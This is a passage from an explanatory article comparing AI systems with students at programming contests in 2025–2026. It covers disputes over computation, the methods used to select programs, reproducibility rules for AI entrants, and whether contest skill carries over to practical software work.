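Critics object that the companies used an undisclosed amount of computation and many parallel attempts, while each human team had three students sharing one computer. Arizona State University reports of its own team that, with under two minutes left, Benjamin Jeter was still typing while two teammates checked the screen over his shoulder. The judge accepted the team's ninth and last solution, to Problem B, in minute 298. Defenders reply that the AI systems had the same problems, judge and time limit as the human teams, and that machines shouldn't be held to human limits on resources.

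Both sides are right, but about different claims. The critics' objections don't undermine the claim that the systems can solve these problems within five hours. The contest problems were new, and each program had to pass hidden tests, however many computers the systems used to produce it.

OpenAI's system also had to recognise a good program, however much computing power it used. The ICPC does not cap submissions as the IOI does, and one user in jonathanirvings' thread worried that an entrant might flood the judge with them. OpenAI's system sent 20 in total. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, so if it generated thousands of candidates, it had to pick the right one for each of those problems without the judge's help.

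The critics' case against the speed comparison is much stronger. Penalty time is higher for anyone who has to work through the problems in turn. Suppose ten problems take 20 minutes each. A team that solves them one after another finishes at minutes 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200, for a total of 1,100. An entrant that works on all ten at once finishes them all at minute 20, for a total of 200, even though it solves each problem no faster. Students can think about different problems at the same time, but they have to take turns at the keyboard. The gap between 677 and 1,116 minutes therefore doesn't show that Gemini reasons faster than the Tokyo team.

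Claims that AI "beat" the students are only partly supported. OpenAI's system solved more problems than the students in the time allowed, and the ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems they solve. It is unknown whether the system would have done so with one computer, or on a budget comparable to the cost of three students for an afternoon. Particle News' *Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think earns gold level at ICPC* notes that Google has not disclosed how much computation it used either, so the contest can't show that either system solved the problems more cheaply.

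Users in jonathanirvings' thread suspected that OpenAI's special environment gave it more resources than Google. Without figures on resources from either company, the fact that OpenAI solved 12 problems and Google 10 doesn't establish which had the better model.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the IOI, because students don't share a computer and speed doesn't count. The imbalance in computation remains, and it makes the results of the five students who outscored OpenAI's ensemble look better, since each worked alone on one computer. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that no AI system is known to have outscored the best student at an olympiad until the following year.

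## What has been concluded from the results, and what has happened since?

The two companies interpreted their results in Baku differently. Lin and Cheng called Gemini's result "a significant step on our path toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They argued that contest problems demand the same skills as designing a drug or a microchip: understanding a complex problem, planning a solution in several steps and carrying it out flawlessly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad called his company's perfect score a fitting conclusion to a run of olympiad results and named the discovery of new knowledge as the next frontier.

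Lin and Cheng also presented Gemini as a partner for human programmers, noting that its programs and the best human ones would together have solved all 12 problems. But OpenAI's system solved all 12 on its own, so the World Finals in Baku are a weak example of people and AI needing to work together.

A more basic objection to the comparison with drugs and microchips is that contest problems are short and fully specified, and a judge checks the answer within moments. The statement of Problem C gave the capacity of every station's ducts in exact percentages and defined the quantity to maximise. An engineer in a real factory would have to measure the leaks, and might find that maximising the supply to the worst-supplied reservoir was the wrong goal. Even Ginsburg, whose team at Nvidia trains models for these contests, warns that its findings may not generalize beyond competitive programming.

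### Gold with models that anyone can download

A gold-level score is also weaker evidence of a leap in reasoning if a less capable model can reach it with enough attempts. In October 2025, Samadi and colleagues reached gold level this way on the 2025 olympiad's tasks, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran it after the contest and kept to 50 submissions per task.

The GenCluster method generated and grouped programs much as o1-ioi did, with 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, about 195,000 in all. The new part was a tournament in which the model compared the program with the longest reasoning from each group with those from ten randomly chosen groups. The system ranked the groups by wins and submitted programs from the top of the ranking.

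This earned 446.75 points, 8.45 above the gold threshold. Submitting randomly chosen programs from the same pool earned 300.10, so the selection method added almost 150 points. Preferring the largest groups, as AlphaCode had done, earned 299.87, no better than random selection. When a task is so hard that correct programs are rare, the most common answer is often wrong.

The margin over the threshold is small and comes from a single run. Samadi and colleagues also compared their selection methods on the same six tasks, which may make the winning method look better than it is. The method needs a lot of computation. The model processed about 7.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to write the programs, and about the same number for the tournament.

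The Chinese company DeepSeek needed far fewer programs. Liu, Mei, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that a variant of the model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, scored 492 points on the same tasks, enough for tenth place. It wrote 500 programs per task without using tools. The team discarded programs that failed the sample tests, were too long or came with a statement that the model could not solve the task, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning.

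That selection rule is nearly the one OpenAI had used for o3. When Samadi and colleagues picked the longest reasoning with gpt-oss-120b, they got only 277.36 points, less than from random choice. The difference probably lies mostly in the models, since a crude rule is good enough if a large share of the programs are right.

On the Baku problems, Speciale solved 10 of 12, with 32 candidate solutions per problem. It missed B and G, apparently the same two that Gemini missed. It was less efficient than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. On Codeforces problems, Speciale used an average of 77,000 tokens to reach a rating of 2701, while Gemini 3.0 Pro used 22,000 to reach 2708.

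By September 2026, even a small model could reach gold level on the 2025 tasks. Ginsburg's team started from one with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time, and measured what each stage of preparation added:

- The original model scored 130 points with one program per task.
- Training it to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 280.
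- Reinforcement learning added only 11 more, for 291.
- A procedure called GenCorrect brought the score to 468.

GenCorrect runs in five rounds. In each, the model writes up to 200 programs for a task, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible. The judge returns a score for every subtask. The next round's prompt includes the best scores so far and three earlier programs, so the model can keep what works and focus on the unsolved subtasks. Later rounds also add programs and submissions, so the gain doesn't come from the feedback alone.

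The small gain from reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience with o3, but the training was brief and started from a model that had already learned a great deal by imitation. The model tried each problem 16 times, earning 1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else, and learned from the differences between attempts. This method also limited the training, because the model could learn nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts failed or all 16 succeeded.

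| System, on the IOI 2025 tasks | Programs generated | Score (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 500 per task | 492 |
| Nvidia's small model with GenCorrect | up to 1,000 per task | 468.2 (average) |
| Nvidia's large model with GenCorrect | up to 1,000 per task | 502.0 (average) |

All four systems attempted the tasks after the olympiad and kept to the limit of 50 submissions per task. Nvidia removed those tasks from its own training data, but its teacher model dates from 2026 and might have been trained on published solutions.

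Search still matters a great deal. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in Ginsburg's comparison, averaged about 396 points with one program per task, about 42 short of gold. One attempt is a harsh test, since students can revise and resubmit. But the result means that a gold-level score measures a model together with its search procedure, and is weak evidence of how well the model reasons in a single try.

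### The contests of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI entered another "Humans vs AI" match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, this time in the algorithm division, where problems require exact solutions. The Decoder reports that its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problems C or E.

The system needed about three hours for problem D. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that it had usually finished earlier contests within an hour, and that six months earlier it couldn't have solved most of these problems. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model in Tokyo the year before, said AtCoder's algorithm problems require a lot of thought and relatively little coding. In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues had found that models coded well but missed the key idea. The result is therefore strong evidence that this weakness no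 longer held back the best systems.

The International Olympiad in Informatics was slower to decide what to do about AI. When its International Committee met in February 2026, the secretary, J.P. Pretti, pointed out that the committee had not yet agreed to the AI contest that Tan wanted to hold in Tashkent that August. According to the IOI minutes, interest was "cautious but open", and the committee set up a working group. Fredrik Niemelä wanted a clear plan by June, and the scientific committee asked for clear requirements.

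AI was also already making work for the organisers, because nine of the 57 tasks proposed for the olympiad were low-quality and AI-generated.

The IOI's published contest rules for Tashkent cover only the students, not AI entrants. The olympiad drew 386 students from 97 countries, according to Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026). Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

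Nvidia ran its large model on the tasks during the contest, before they were public, and scored 535.4. Ginsburg reports that the system worked within the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It used the olympiad's submission platform, so the organisers evidently cooperated, but it was not an official entrant and nobody from the IOI supervised it. Nvidia discloses this in a footnote to its paper, with the kind of disclaimer the IOI had drafted for online entrants a year earlier.

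The team had prepared this version specifically for the olympiad, using the 2025 tasks for practice. At its peak, the system ran on 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For each task, it could write 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. In that last round, it ran the candidate programs on generated tests to choose the final ten submissions.

To fit so many attempts into five hours, the team made the model 3.7 times as fast by storing its numbers at lower precision and changing how it generated text. The team accepted a drop in the average score for a single attempt on the 2025 tasks, from 59.4% to 52.8%, because it judged that the extra attempts would more than make up for the loss.

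The special preparations may have helped, but the evidence is thin. After the contest, the team ran the standard five-round procedure on the same tasks five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The live score falls inside that range, so the preparations may have added nothing. The lowest of the five runs would also have finished just behind Xu.

Whether an AI outscored the best student also depended on the year's tasks. OpenAI's 2025 score of 533.29 was almost the same as Nvidia's, but it was 58 points below the winner's. The students found the 2026 tasks harder, and the gold threshold fell from 438.30 to 361.12. Nvidia's general-purpose version of the large model averaged 502 on the 2025 tasks, 89 points below that year's winning score.

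### Awards only for results that a jury can reproduce

Another student contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), adopted stricter terms for AI in 2026. At its August event in Astana, it opened a separate track for AI models, which companies could enter remotely, as in Sucre. They had to declare any internet access, search tools, additional agents and human-written prompts each model used, and the organisers expected them to publish each model's running costs. People could start a run, watch it and restart a failed service, but not correct or improve the answers.

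The jury would give awards only to open-weight or publicly accessible models whose results it could reproduce. A company could enter one internal model, which would receive a rank but no award. OpenAI's entry in Baku relied on an unreleased model, so it would not have been eligible for an award under this rule.

Rerunning the model partly makes up for the missing supervision. If the jury runs the same model and gets about the same score, secret human help can't have contributed much to the original result. But the jury has to decide what counts as "about the same", since Nvidia's five runs on identical tasks differed by up to 51 points. The jury may also struggle to afford a rerun of a system that used hundreds of specialised chips.

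Commercial interests also remained in the track. Each company could nominate a member of the jury, subject to approval. Companies could enter one model for free and a further one for €25,000, while sponsors could enter two for free. The rules did prevent companies from publicising their own claims to have beaten students, because only the IOAI would publish comparisons with people.

### Does skill at contests carry over to other work?

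*DeepSeek-V3.2* contains some evidence on this, because Liu and colleagues compared several models on both contest problems and practical tasks. The practical tests included SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which it completes tasks through a computer's command line.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
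| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1480 | 77.2% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2386 | 73.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2537 | 74.9% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google) | 2708 | 76.2% | 54.2% |

Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the weakest at contests but the best at repairing software. Under the usual chess rating formula, it would beat GPT-5 in about one contest in 440, yet it did better than GPT-5 on both practical tests. The sample is small and the test conditions varied somewhat, but a model evidently didn't need to be a strong contestant to do this kind of work well.

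A comparison within a single model is more favourable to Lin and Cheng. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with long reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning added one percentage point on SWE-bench Verified, and between 7 and 12 points on three sets of tasks that required software tools that were not used in its reinforcement learning. So the step-by-step reasoning that wins contests also helps with some unfamiliar work, though DeepSeek had also trained the model to reason while using other tools.

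In all these tests, as in the contests, a program can check the result, which also makes such tasks useful for training. Liu and colleagues had an AI agent invent thousands of tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. One was to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depended on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search.

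Scores on such tasks are weak evidence of how well a system can discover new knowledge, which Rohaninejad called the next frontier, or do work whose quality people have to judge. Without an automatic check, a system has to rely on its own judgement, which can be poor. Samadi and colleagues warn that in their tournament, the model could choose a program because of its style, its length or how well the model had explained it, rather than because it was correct.
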